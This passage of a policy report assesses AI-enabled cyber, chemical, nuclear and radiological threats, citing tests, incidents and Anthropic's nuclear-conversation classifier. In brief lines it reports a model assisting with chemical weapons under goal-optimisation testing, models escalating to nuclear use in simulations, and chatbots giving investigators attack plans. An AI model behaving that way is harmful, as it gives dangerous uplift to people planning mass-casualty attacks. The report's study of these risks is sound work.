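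The percentage is the weakest part of the account, because a model that sends thousands of requests will produce most of the activity in any operation, even if people make every difficult decision. The claim that the campaign happened is more credible, because a company has little to gain from inventing a misuse of its own product, although it may partly welcome a story about how powerful that product is. The later range results make a high degree of autonomy easier to believe, but they can't show what happened in 2025.

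Since then, reports have come from governments as well as companies. CISA, the American civilian cybersecurity agency, said that by November 2026 it had responded to "numerous incidents" in which attackers used software that lets AI agents run hacking tools. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that the victims included federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. State-backed groups and extortion gangs use such software. AI-assisted attacks have also recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

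Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) adds that suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the American government and argues that the United States should speed up its work on AI for attack and defence, so its account needs independent confirmation. The paper also cites the attack on Hugging Face, which was not misuse.

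These reports show that attackers use AI, and not only in one disputed case. They contain much less evidence of how much difference it makes. An attack can be called "AI-assisted" whether an AI agent ran most of the intrusion or a criminal used a model to correct the grammar in an email. CISA did not give a total, estimate the damage or compare the attacks with what the attackers would have done without AI.

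British figures are some evidence against the claim that AI had already caused a surge in serious attacks by the summer of 2026. In the year to 31 August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, helped with 337 of them and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. It had classed 204 incidents as nationally significant the year before, so the number of serious attacks appears to have fallen while test scores rose steeply. However, the centre may have changed how it counts, and the year ended just before Astra's release.

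The same annual review found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including deceptive emails and the misuse of real accounts. This suggests that attackers don't need a model that can do original research, because so many organisations can be breached by simpler methods.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner, who can then repair it. An unnamed US official told reporters that Anthropic's Mythos had identified flaws within hours in a test of highly secure, classified government systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official added that this did not mean the model could have exploited them in that time.

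Senator Mark Warner had given a more dramatic account of the same testing. He told a Senate hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed this to the head of the NSA. The two accounts differ on the most important point, which is whether the tool broke into the systems or only found weaknesses in them. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment. The official's narrower version is safer to use because Warner was repeating, in a brief remark, what someone else had told him. In both versions, the government learned about the flaws from a friendly test.

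Defenders have several advantages. They can inspect their own code and settings, which attackers often have to guess. They can run a model for weeks without worrying about being detected. When a software maker fixes a flaw, the fix can protect every customer who installs it and leave attackers with one fewer flaw to find. Developers can also give defenders early access to a new model, as Anthropic did with Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing.

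Over two weeks, AISI staff used several advanced models to look for mistakes in the settings of a test copy of AISI's own research platform, and AISI found and fixed several real problems. The exercise was small and AISI is unusually expert, so it shows that this approach can work, but the results may not be typical.

More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives made a related argument in a letter to the administration when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. They said the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that withdrawing them would hurt American defenders while rivals kept improving. Many of the signatories used AI models in their own security work, so they had an interest in access. But their point about substitutes is strong, because restricting one model does little to stop attackers who have a comparable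 alternative, and defenders still lose the tool.

The argument that AI helps attackers more than defenders starts with the delay between finding a flaw and repairing it. Someone has to write and test a fix, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. A hospital may be unable to restart a scanner in the middle of the day, and some industrial equipment runs for decades on software that nobody maintains any more. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is, and AI can help them exploit it sooner.

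Attackers can gain from AI even when it also helps defenders, if it shortens the attackers' work more. In an invented example, attackers need 30 days to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack, and a hospital needs 20 days to install the fix, so the hospital is safe with ten days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days and the hospital's to ten, the hospital is exposed for eight days.

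Haigh's advice to fix flaws within hours rather than days suggests that the NCSC sees the same problem. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, notes that defenders can get an alert in seconds but may still take an hour to decide to take an important system offline. Some of the new intrusions go from first access to stolen data in minutes.

Roth also thinks AI will change who gets attacked. Skilled hackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, and a small firm with an odd, neglected website usually faced little more than crude automated scans. An AI agent costs little enough to run that attackers can use one to examine that website closely. This would hurt the organisations least able to use AI for their own defence.

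For now, however, the agents tend to be fast and noisy, which makes them more likely to run into decoys and tripwires that defenders have set. This fits Irregular's finding that Astra was no better than its predecessor at evading detection. An organisation can benefit from this weakness only if it has a security team that is watching and has the authority to disconnect machines quickly.

Defenders will probably gain more where they control the software, can update it quickly and have early access to the best models, as large technology companies and a few government agencies do. Attackers will probably gain more against hospitals, local councils and factories with old equipment, at least for some years. The balance could later shift towards defence if AI lets software makers remove most flaws before they sell a product, but the owners of old systems may not have replaced them by then.

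Alex Hornberger, a technical director at the US Defense Information Systems Agency, wants agencies to respond to AI by focusing more on limiting what an intruder can do after getting in and less on patching every flaw, according to MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats*. This is sensible when new flaws appear faster than anyone can fix them. It would also reduce the harm from attacks that don't involve AI.

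### First on imminence, disputed on severity

Cyberattacks are the most imminent of the four threats by almost any standard. Plenty of people already carry them out every day, they risk little if they fail, and the attacks involve the kind of work models do best. The evidence also covers more of the steps from intention to harm than it does for any other threat, because it includes attacks on real victims as well as test scores.

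The NCSC considers it highly likely that ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until they pay) with AI-powered components will hit Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said there could be an unprecedented rise in incidents within months. He blamed long-tolerated weaknesses rather than new methods of attack.

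The severity of the attacks is much less certain. No known cyberattack has killed people on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear explosion, but deaths do occur. King's College Hospital in London found that a 2024 ransomware attack on a company that ran its blood tests had contributed to a patient's death by delaying a test result. Most of the harm is financial, though. Gangs that live on ransoms need their victims to stay in business, and the centre thinks AI is unlikely to change what attackers want (NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026)).

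Some people expect worse because many attacks could happen at once. Recovery depends on specialists who can help only so many victims in a week, so a hundred simultaneous attacks could do more than a hundred times the damage of one. Together, repeated attacks could also pass harm thresholds that single attacks haven't reached. Twenty attacks the size of NotPetya in one year, if counted together, would reach the range that OpenAI calls severe harm. A state at war might also want destruction rather than money, and Horne named China as the country best placed to use AI against British infrastructure.

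There is strong evidence for frequent cyberattacks that do moderate harm, but only weak evidence for a cyber catastrophe. To kill thousands of people, an attack would have to disable physical systems and keep them disabled while their operators tried to restore service by hand. AISI's Cooling Tower result concerns industrial systems, but the test range was undefended and had no real machinery or staff, so the result does little to help estimate how many people an attack on a power grid would kill.

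## Chemical weapons: the evidence

States and terrorists have used chemical weapons far more often than biological, radiological or nuclear ones. But there is less public evidence on whether AI makes chemical weapons easier to get than there is for biological weapons.

Chemical weapons are among the threats governments test for first partly because they have been used before. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) mentions their use in the First World War, the Syrian civil war and a series of recent assassinations. Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 14 people, showed that a private group could also make a nerve agent.

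The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is another reason. Its 193 member states may not develop, make, store or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else do so. The convention has inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whereas the treaty on biological weapons has none.

Some of the knowledge needed to make chemical weapons also carries over from ordinary chemistry. People who make medicines, pesticides and dyes have to plan reactions and work out why one has failed. AI companies want their models to be good at this because chemists will pay for the help. These improvements could unintentionally make a model more useful to someone trying to make a chemical weapon.

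According to *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, concern about the misuse of research has focused for two decades on biology and powerful AI. OpenAI tests biology first, which is a sensible use of a limited number of testers, but it means the shortage of alarming results in chemistry is only weak evidence of safety.

### What testers have published

The UK AI Security Institute has a private set of more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. Human experts scored 48% on the full set and 38% on the questions about experiments that go wrong.

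The institute concluded in late 2025 that models outperformed such experts in both biology and chemistry. But it also described chemistry as "quickly catching up". The leads it gave in its text, of up to 60% on general questions and almost 90% on troubleshooting, were over biologists.

Models could have a smaller lead over experts in chemistry than in biology without being worse at chemistry, because the chemists scored higher. A model that scored 61% on both sets of general questions would be 60% better than the biologists, who scored 38%, but only 27% better than the chemists, who scored 48%.

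The institute's more practical results, including its comparison of beginners with and without AI, are mostly about biology. The institute mentions pictures of glassware, so its questions with photographs may include some chemistry, but it doesn't name the tasks.

AI companies have published even less that is specific to chemistry. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) lists 12 automated tests from the safety reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting different versions of a test separately. Only one, in Google's report, refers to chemistry in its name. The list excludes trials with people and attempts by specialists to get dangerous help from the models, so the companies may have examined chemistry in those ways.

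Later reports follow a similar pattern. The section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests in Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* has only one heading for results, "Biological risk". For Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, Anthropic gave a single verdict on chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model gave limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop them, but acknowledged some uncertainty.

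In a widely reported disclosure in February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had assisted with chemical weapons development in tests that pushed it to optimise its goals, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. This is evidence that the model did not always refuse, but not evidence of uplift, because the help may have been no better than what a search engine provides.

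Meta tested uplift directly and described the exercise in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models. Pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictitious biological or chemical attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and a Llama model. Those with the model did not do significantly better, either overall or on the chemical plans alone. But the model is now old, and the participants only had to write a plan.

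A laboratory trial in chemistry could have beginners make a harmless medicine or dye. They would need many of the same general skills as for making a chemical weapon, but they would not have to protect themselves from the product. Their success rate would therefore probably overstate beginners' ability to make a real weapon.

### One threshold for two kinds of weapon

Companies usually assess chemical and biological weapons together, so they can publish a conclusion about chemical weapons without publishing a chemistry result. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds each cover "chemical or biological weapons", and its 2026 risk report also groups them when describing possible attacks. OpenAI also has one category for both.

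A joint threshold for chemical and biological weapons saves effort, since the same specialists can often judge both subjects and the same filters can block dangerous questions about either. The boundary between the two is also unclear. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both cover toxins, chemists now build biological molecules, and factories use enzymes to make chemicals. With a joint threshold, a request about a toxin can't be missed because two teams each think the other is responsible for it.

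The disadvantage is that strong evidence from biology alone can put a model over the threshold, because the model only has to give enough help with either chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and the resulting safeguards are justified even if all the evidence came from biology. At worst, they unnecessarily block some honest chemists' questions.

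Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers new chemical weapons as well as new biological ones, so deciding that a model has not crossed it requires evidence about both. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, identifies the most recently introduced automated test for CB-2 as one on designing RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. A model could do badly on that test and still be able to help an expert design a poison, though Anthropic may have good evidence about chemistry from other tests.

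Under a joint threshold, biological and chemical weapons also count as equally serious dangers, but Anthropic does not always treat them that way. Its draft bill would let a judge halt a model over a biological weapon but not a chemical one. This is reasonable because a pandemic would be much worse than a chemical attack.

Companies could keep the joint safeguards and report their chemistry results separately, as the UK AI Security Institute does with its expert scores. This would take little work if they already have the results. If they don't, outsiders should know that before they rely on a "no".

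### The drug-design experiment of 2022

The best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons used drug-discovery software rather than a language model. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, to speak at a 2021 conference about how its technology could be misused. The company's researchers wrote that they had never thought about this before.

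*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a talk by Ekins, the chief executive of a drug discovery company, reproduces part of the paper that followed. The company's program proposed new molecules and scored them as possible medicines, normally lowering a molecule's score if it was likely to be toxic. The researchers reversed that part of the scoring, and in less than six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met their target. Some were known chemical weapons, but many were new, and the program predicted that these would be more toxic than the known ones.

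Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues published the result in 2022 and withheld details of the method. The journal's editor and reviewers then removed more. Ekins says publishing the result led to more discussion of misuse, but he has also asked whether they should have published it at all.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that the experiment showed how easily researchers could redirect a program built to find medicines, not how poisonous the molecules were.

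An attacker would still have a lot of work to do with such a list. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in five of the molecules is as toxic as predicted, that a skilled chemist could make one in five of those, and that one in four of the molecules made is stable enough to keep. Only 400 of the 40,000 would meet all three conditions. The attacker wouldn't know which 400, and would have to try about 100 molecules on average to find the first. Each attempt could take weeks and might produce an unfamiliar and very dangerous substance.

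Margaret Kosal, a specialist in weapons policy, makes a similar point in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*. She thinks such tools could help an extremely motivated group, such as a sophisticated state programme, design chemicals. But the group would still need expertise and materials to make them and handle them safely. This is difficult for known chemicals and harder for new ones, because nobody has studied how the new ones behave.

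Most attackers would have little reason to do that extra work. Brackmann and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the 2022 paper, note that traditional agents are easier to make than new ones. The convention would still cover a new poison, because its definition includes any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. But the poison might not be on the lists inspectors use, which could make it attractive to a state that wanted to hide a programme.

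### Which obstacles AI could ease

A scientific working group set up by the OPCW examined what has made chemical weapons hard to produce illegally. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the need for tacit knowledge, access to ingredients, specialised equipment and supply chains. The tacit knowledge includes knowing how to find out why a reaction failed and how to produce larger amounts.

AI can help most with planning. The working group says that specialised chemistry programs can already suggest ways to make a molecule and shorten the search for a workable one. How much this helps depends on the group's expertise. If 60% of groups with a trained chemist already get past the planning stage, perfect advice could raise their overall chance of success by at most two-thirds. If only 10% of groups without a chemist get past it, perfect advice could raise their chance tenfold, but they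 are also more likely to fail later.

No model can supply the controlled ingredients, and an unusual order may attract attention. The main concern is that AI might find a method that uses uncontrolled chemicals. This could weaken the restrictions, although the attacker would still have to obtain those chemicals and make the method work.

The danger to the maker is harder to judge. Members of Aum Shinrikyo fell ill from leaks at their own plant, even though the group had trained chemists. A model could give useful safety advice, but its mistakes would also do more harm than they do in biology. A beginner who follows bad advice about a nerve agent could die, while beginners in the virus trial who followed bad advice lost time and materials.

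Making larger amounts is another obstacle, because a reaction that works in a small flask may fail or become dangerous in a larger vessel. AI could help diagnose some of these problems, but only if the attacker notices the relevant details and can describe them. The attacker also needs suitable equipment and somewhere to put it.

Many attacks kill fewer people than the attackers intended because delivery is difficult. The sarin Aum Shinrikyo released in Tokyo was impure and its method of release was crude, which probably saved many lives. The published chemistry tests barely cover delivery, so they are a poor guide to whether AI would make it easier.

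Automated laboratories could eventually ease several of these obstacles at once. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and machines do the experiment. The OPCW's working group cites a RAND study that found 15 organisations offering such services. Someone using AI to plan the work could in principle have a complex molecule made without touching the ingredients or knowing how to use the equipment. Inspectors who look for suspicious purchases might then see only part of the activity.

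Cloud laboratories have reason to check customers and their orders now, but they aren't yet an easy way to get a weapon. The most automated laboratories are still mainly in advanced research centres. The company that runs a cloud laboratory also receives the instructions and handles the materials, so it has more chance to notice a dangerous job than the seller of a single chemical does.

For now, AI advice would probably be most useful to people who already have some training, a workplace and a source of materials. It could save them time on planning and troubleshooting. There is much less reason to think it would enable a beginner to carry out an attack that kills many people.

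### What the chemical weapons body has done

The OPCW's scientific advisers have followed the subject for more than a decade. In 2012 they noted the growth of chemical databases. They included a section on AI and related computing in a 2018 report and held a workshop on AI in chemistry in 2022. In October 2024 the organisation and Morocco held a conference in Rabat, which 190 people from 46 member states attended.

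The working group met throughout 2025. Its 15 members came from universities, the technology and chemical industries, and the OPCW's scientific advisory board. They agreed on 16 recommendations, half of which concern the organisation's own inspections, staffing and training. For example, they want AI to help process the declarations that member states submit, with experts checking the results.

Several other recommendations deal with misuse. The group wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, especially those that don't check their users. It also recommends a list of warning signs that governments could use to recognise misuse, such as unusual patterns of questions or work on toxic chemicals without a legitimate purpose.

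The most ambitious proposal is for the OPCW to use AI to look for unknown chemical weapons and for ways to make known ones from uncontrolled ingredients. Governments could then close gaps in their controls before an attacker found them. The results would themselves be dangerous, so the OPCW would have to protect them at least as carefully as Urbina and his colleagues protected the details they withheld.

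The working group acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI. It suggests that the OPCW contribute to certification standards and make the convention better known among AI developers. Detecting the warning signs would depend on these developers' help, because they can see what their users ask and the inspectors can't. But the convention binds states, so unless a company volunteers the information, its government would have to require it.

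## Nuclear and radiological weapons: the evidence

Official lists usually put nuclear and radiological weapons together, but the material for a radiological device is much easier to get, and the device would probably kill few people. There is little public evidence on how much AI helps with either, mainly because governments keep the most relevant results secret.

### The barrier to a nuclear weapon

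Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, doubts that the bomb ever had a "secret" whose protection could have stopped its spread. In his essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), he writes that Manhattan Project scientists knew this before their first test in 1945, because more and more people understood the physics. But only two isotopes (forms of an element) are suitable for a weapon's core, so international controls concentrate on the material. Inspectors account for what each state without nuclear weapons holds and check that nobody has diverted any.

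In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed one on paper from public sources. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* reports that the government classified his work. No private group is publicly known to have built a nuclear weapon in the fifty years since. A paper design leaves out a lot of difficult work, such as machining the core, but AI might help with some of it.

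The difficulty of getting material limits an attacker's chance of success, but AI could still multiply that chance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting enough material and then a 20% chance of turning it into a working weapon. Its overall chance is 1 in 5,000. If AI raises the 20% to 80%, the overall chance becomes 1 in 1,250, four times as high, even though AI did not help the group get the material. For a weapon that would kill 100,000 people, the expected deaths per attempt rise from 20 to 80.

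The difficulty of getting material is therefore a good reason to think a nuclear attack unlikely, but a weaker reason to think AI makes no difference. But a rise from 20% to 80% is probably far too large an estimate, because a group that could get the material would probably also have experts or a state's help. If its chance of success at the later stage were already 70%, AI that raised it to 80% would increase the overall chance by only a seventh.

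### States and private groups

Hersman and colleagues think AI could help both states and private groups get more sophisticated chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For nuclear weapons, states would probably gain more, because they can obtain the necessary nuclear material.

Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT who used to work for the US Joint Staff, thinks AI will mainly improve weapon design in countries that already have advanced weapons. In his essay for the Federation of American Scientists, he writes that AI can speed up design only with plenty of data on how weapons perform. The United States has the most, from its past nuclear tests, and Russia, Britain and France might benefit too. Without such data, he thinks, AI is unlikely to change how nuclear weapons spread to new countries. China could be an exception, because it has the money and computing power but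 fewer past tests. If it got more data or resumed full-scale testing, its designs might improve very quickly.

Long's argument is about design, but a country that wants its first bomb may have more trouble producing the fissile material. An enrichment plant is a large industrial project, and an AI model that helps ordinary factories find faults might help there too. This is probably the most plausible way for AI to help a new nuclear state, though it would be hard to test outside a government laboratory. An AI company's safeguards would do little to prevent it, because a state can run an open-weight model on its own computers. Inspectors and intelligence agencies have a better chance, since such a project takes years and employs many people.

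A private group would gain much less from AI unless it had already stolen or bought uranium or plutonium. Guarding these materials better is therefore also a defence against AI misuse, whichever model the group uses.

### Why a radiological device is a different problem

The barrier to a radiological device is getting the radioactive material, because the hospitals and factories that own the strongest sources need licences and must guard them. Someone who removes a source from its shielding may also be badly injured before harming anyone else.

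Building a device that only spreads radioactive material takes much less specialised knowledge than building a nuclear bomb, so a model can help less. It might help an attacker plan an attack or deceive a supplier who doesn't check customers properly. Regulators can make that deception harder by having suppliers confirm each licence with the office that issued it.

Private groups could get radioactive material long before language models existed. In 1995, Chechen separatists hid a radioactive source in a Moscow park and told a television station where it was. They did not disperse it, but they still frightened people, and fear is a large part of the harm a radiological attack would do. Much of the remaining harm would come from contamination, as it did in the Goiânia accident. An attack could close part of a city and cost more than $1 billion without killing 50 people, so it might meet the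 threshold in a law such as California's SB 53 on cost alone.

AI would probably help private groups more than states with radiological weapons, because a device that spreads contamination has little military use. But the gain is likely to be small. A radiological attack is more imminent than a nuclear attack by a private group and far less severe, so a single assessment of "nuclear and radiological risk" could mislead. A model that can't help build a nuclear bomb might still help somewhat in planning a radiological attack.

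### Why a developer can't mark the answers

A developer without the classified knowledge needed to grade a model's answers about nuclear weapons might compile an answer key from public sources, but American law could restrict even that. Zhang and Henderson discuss a 1979 case in which the journalist Howard Morland used interviews and public information to write an article for *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy sued the magazine, arguing that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas that nobody had published together, and a judge temporarily blocked it. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

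Zhang and Henderson think a court could treat an AI model's answer like Morland's article. An open-weight model's files might themselves be restricted if people could extract the information from them. A person breaks this part of the law only if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe the information will be used to do so. This requirement would protect many developers, but perhaps not one that had publicly warned of the danger and then released the model.

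These legal risks are one more reason for the government to do the testing, but they matter less for radiological devices. The strictest secrecy rules cover nuclear weapon design and the production of weapons material, so they mostly don't apply to a device that only spreads contamination. A developer could hire radiation-safety specialists to mark many of the answers, but it would still know less than the government about thefts and poorly guarded radioactive sources.

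Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds for when a model raises these legal questions, partly because smaller developers can't rely on private conversations with officials. They also question whether restricting information is the right approach if an ordinary person can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets. Controls on material would still work.

### Classified tests and a classifier

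The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a pilot test of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Its experts acted as people trying to misuse the model. Anthropic told Axios that it believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

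Anthropic may not know all of them either. In its May 2025 safety report for Claude Opus 4, it said that it did no nuclear testing of its own and that the NNSA gave it only high-level results and guidance. This protects secrets, but it means that Anthropic also has to take some of the agency's judgement on trust.

After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic an unclassified list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier it announced in August 2025. In tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and flagged no harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) notes that it labelled the other 5.2% of harmful conversations as harmless.

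The test was small, using just over 300 artificial prompts according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. If the published scores cover all of them, about 220 were harmful and 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Even a classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4% of harmless conversations would have had about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80 harmless prompts.

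Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because very few real conversations are dangerous. Suppose people have 100,000 harmless conversations with a model about nuclear subjects and ten dangerous ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would produce 1,000 false alarms. Even if it also caught all ten dangerous ones, only about one flag in a hundred would be correct, so someone would have to review the flags before acting on them.

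Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, the classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second AI system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled them harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying requests from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. This shows it can catch obvious attempts outside the artificial test, but a careful attacker might phrase questions differently.

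The artificial prompts also came from examples the NNSA supplied, so the test measures how well the classifier learned the agency's idea of a worrying conversation. If the NNSA overlooked a danger, the classifier could score perfectly and still miss it. Anthropic has described the classifier mainly as a monitoring tool, though Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reports that the company was also working on blocking worrying conversations.

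The classifier is a reasonable safeguard, but its accuracy is not evidence of uplift, because it sorts conversations by topic and doesn't measure whether Claude's answers would help anyone build a weapon. The decision to build the classifier is very weak evidence that the testers found something worrying, since a company might build one as an inexpensive precaution even if they hadn't.

### Other developers, and the results of 2026

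Anthropic planned to share its method with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that those companies could easily adopt it. It is less clear whether they have. OpenAI has published scores on unclassified nuclear questions for some of its early reasoning models, but acknowledged that a conclusive test would need classified information.

Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* says CAISI's May 2026 agreements with these companies aim to find threats "ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse", but does not mention testing for nuclear risks. The NNSA could test the companies' models without announcing it, so this omission is not good evidence that no such testing takes place.

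Developers have been more open about biology. Anthropic reported that CAISI and other government partners spent a week testing Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to see whether it could give biology experts accurate protocols and workable ideas. There appears to be no comparable public account of testing a 2026 model for nuclear risks. The NNSA ran its first tests on models that are now more than two years old, so those results, even if published, would be a poor guide to what current models can do.

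### Nuclear command and attacks on facilities

Discussions of AI and nuclear weapons often mix the danger that someone builds a weapon with dangers that need different tests. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, universities and other organisations to discuss the subject. In its report, the federation warns that debate becomes unproductive when people treat all the risks of weapons of mass destruction as interchangeable.

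| Danger | Who would use the AI | What could go wrong | What testers would need to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a weapon | A state or group that wants one | A model supplies knowledge or skill they lacked | The model's help, with experts from the weapons laboratories marking it |
| Nuclear command | A government that has nuclear weapons | A false alarm, bad advice or a rushed decision leads to a launch | The whole system, including the officers who use it |
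| Attacks on facilities | A hostile state or other intruder | Intruders damage equipment, steal secrets or weaken the protection of material | The model's cyber skills and the facility's defences |

Governments could create the command risk by using AI in their own forces, even if nobody misused it. Participants at the meeting listed eight possible uses, including weapons research, maintenance, early warning and launch decisions. They thought using AI in research might be less risky, but using it to support decisions could create extreme risks. Some also worried that faster systems might take away the time that slow, human communication gives rival governments to calm a crisis.

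Long thinks AI would add only a modest risk of false alarms to early warning, because computers already do much of that work. He is more worried about a leader who doesn't trust any successor to order a retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimetr that would have enabled a launch without any further order from leaders, once they had switched it on and certain conditions were met. A distrustful leader today might want an AI model for this purpose.

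Kenneth Payne of King's College London led a study in which models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resorted to nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises, according to *Yapay zeka, savaş simülasyonlarında nükleer silahlara başvuruyor*, a Turkish-language report from Kıbrıs Manşet. Other researchers had not yet reviewed the study. Its results are a reason not to give models the authority to launch nuclear weapons, but they don't show whether a model could help someone build one.

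Attacks on nuclear facilities are mainly a cyber problem. Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged the machines Iran was using to enrich uranium. A model with very little knowledge of bombs could help with such an attack, so the NNSA's questions about weapons might not reveal the danger. The official who told the Associated Press about the flaws Mythos found in classified systems did not say any were at nuclear sites, but the test suggests that owners of sensitive facilities should look for such flaws before somebody else finds them. The Federation's report recommends using AI for this search as one of its lower-risk uses in nuclear systems.

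Cyberattacks could also help someone build a weapon, if intruders stole designs or made guarded material easier to steal. For a group without such material, a model's cyber skills might therefore matter more than its knowledge of physics. Even if the computers failed, thieves would still face guards, locks and physical checks of the stock.

### Why CAISI's examples left out nuclear weapons

Low near-term risk is a weak explanation for why the Commerce Department left nuclear and radiological weapons out of its examples in June 2025. Uranium and plutonium were just as hard to get in November 2024, when the TRAINS announcement listed these weapons first. Chemical weapons also stayed among the examples, which would be hard to explain if officials had dropped every threat with a low chance of success.

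The Commerce Department more likely left these weapons to the Energy Department, which could do the classified tests. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an Energy Department laboratory in TRAINS, expected its staff to help find out before release "what risks, if any" models might pose (PNNL, 2024). The work also continued after the Commerce Department's announcement. Anthropic and the NNSA presented their classifier two months later.

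Officials may also have seen secret results that reassured them. Nobody outside the government can rule this out, but the continued work on a classifier is some evidence against it. The public record shows that fissile material is the main barrier to a nuclear weapon and that the American government takes the risk seriously enough to test for it. It doesn't show whether any model has given an attacker useful help beyond what public sources offer, or whether newer models give more help than older ones.

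The NNSA could reduce this uncertainty without releasing its questions by publishing a single judgement for each model on whether it gave meaningful help that public sources did not. But attackers could learn from a "yes" which model to try. If the agency published only the reassuring judgements, they could infer the same thing from a missing one. The agency could avoid this by publishing a judgement only after the developer had fixed the problem, or by reporting on several unnamed models together once a year. The public would learn less from either approach than from prompt judgements on named models, but more than it knows now.

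## What the list leaves out and whether the ranking holds

In the best-documented cases of people using a chatbot to prepare a violent attack, the weapons were ordinary. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes several. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives. A 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot, then stabbed three classmates. The family of a child wounded in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped the attacker.

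No AI-assisted biological or nuclear attack is publicly known. The official lists therefore rank some harms that haven't happened above others that have, and the dangers they omit deserve consideration before anyone accepts that ranking.

### Conventional attacks

In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, reported that four consumer chatbots had given its investigators largely viable plans for a bombing or an attack on the power grid, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

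The investigators worked without the companies' knowledge and spent less than 12 hours on each chatbot. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* explains that they put the plans together using outside sources and their own experience as well as the chatbots' answers. The GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. It also had no comparison group working with a search engine. Anthropic objected that the test could not measure uplift without one, and the GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside its scope (IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*).

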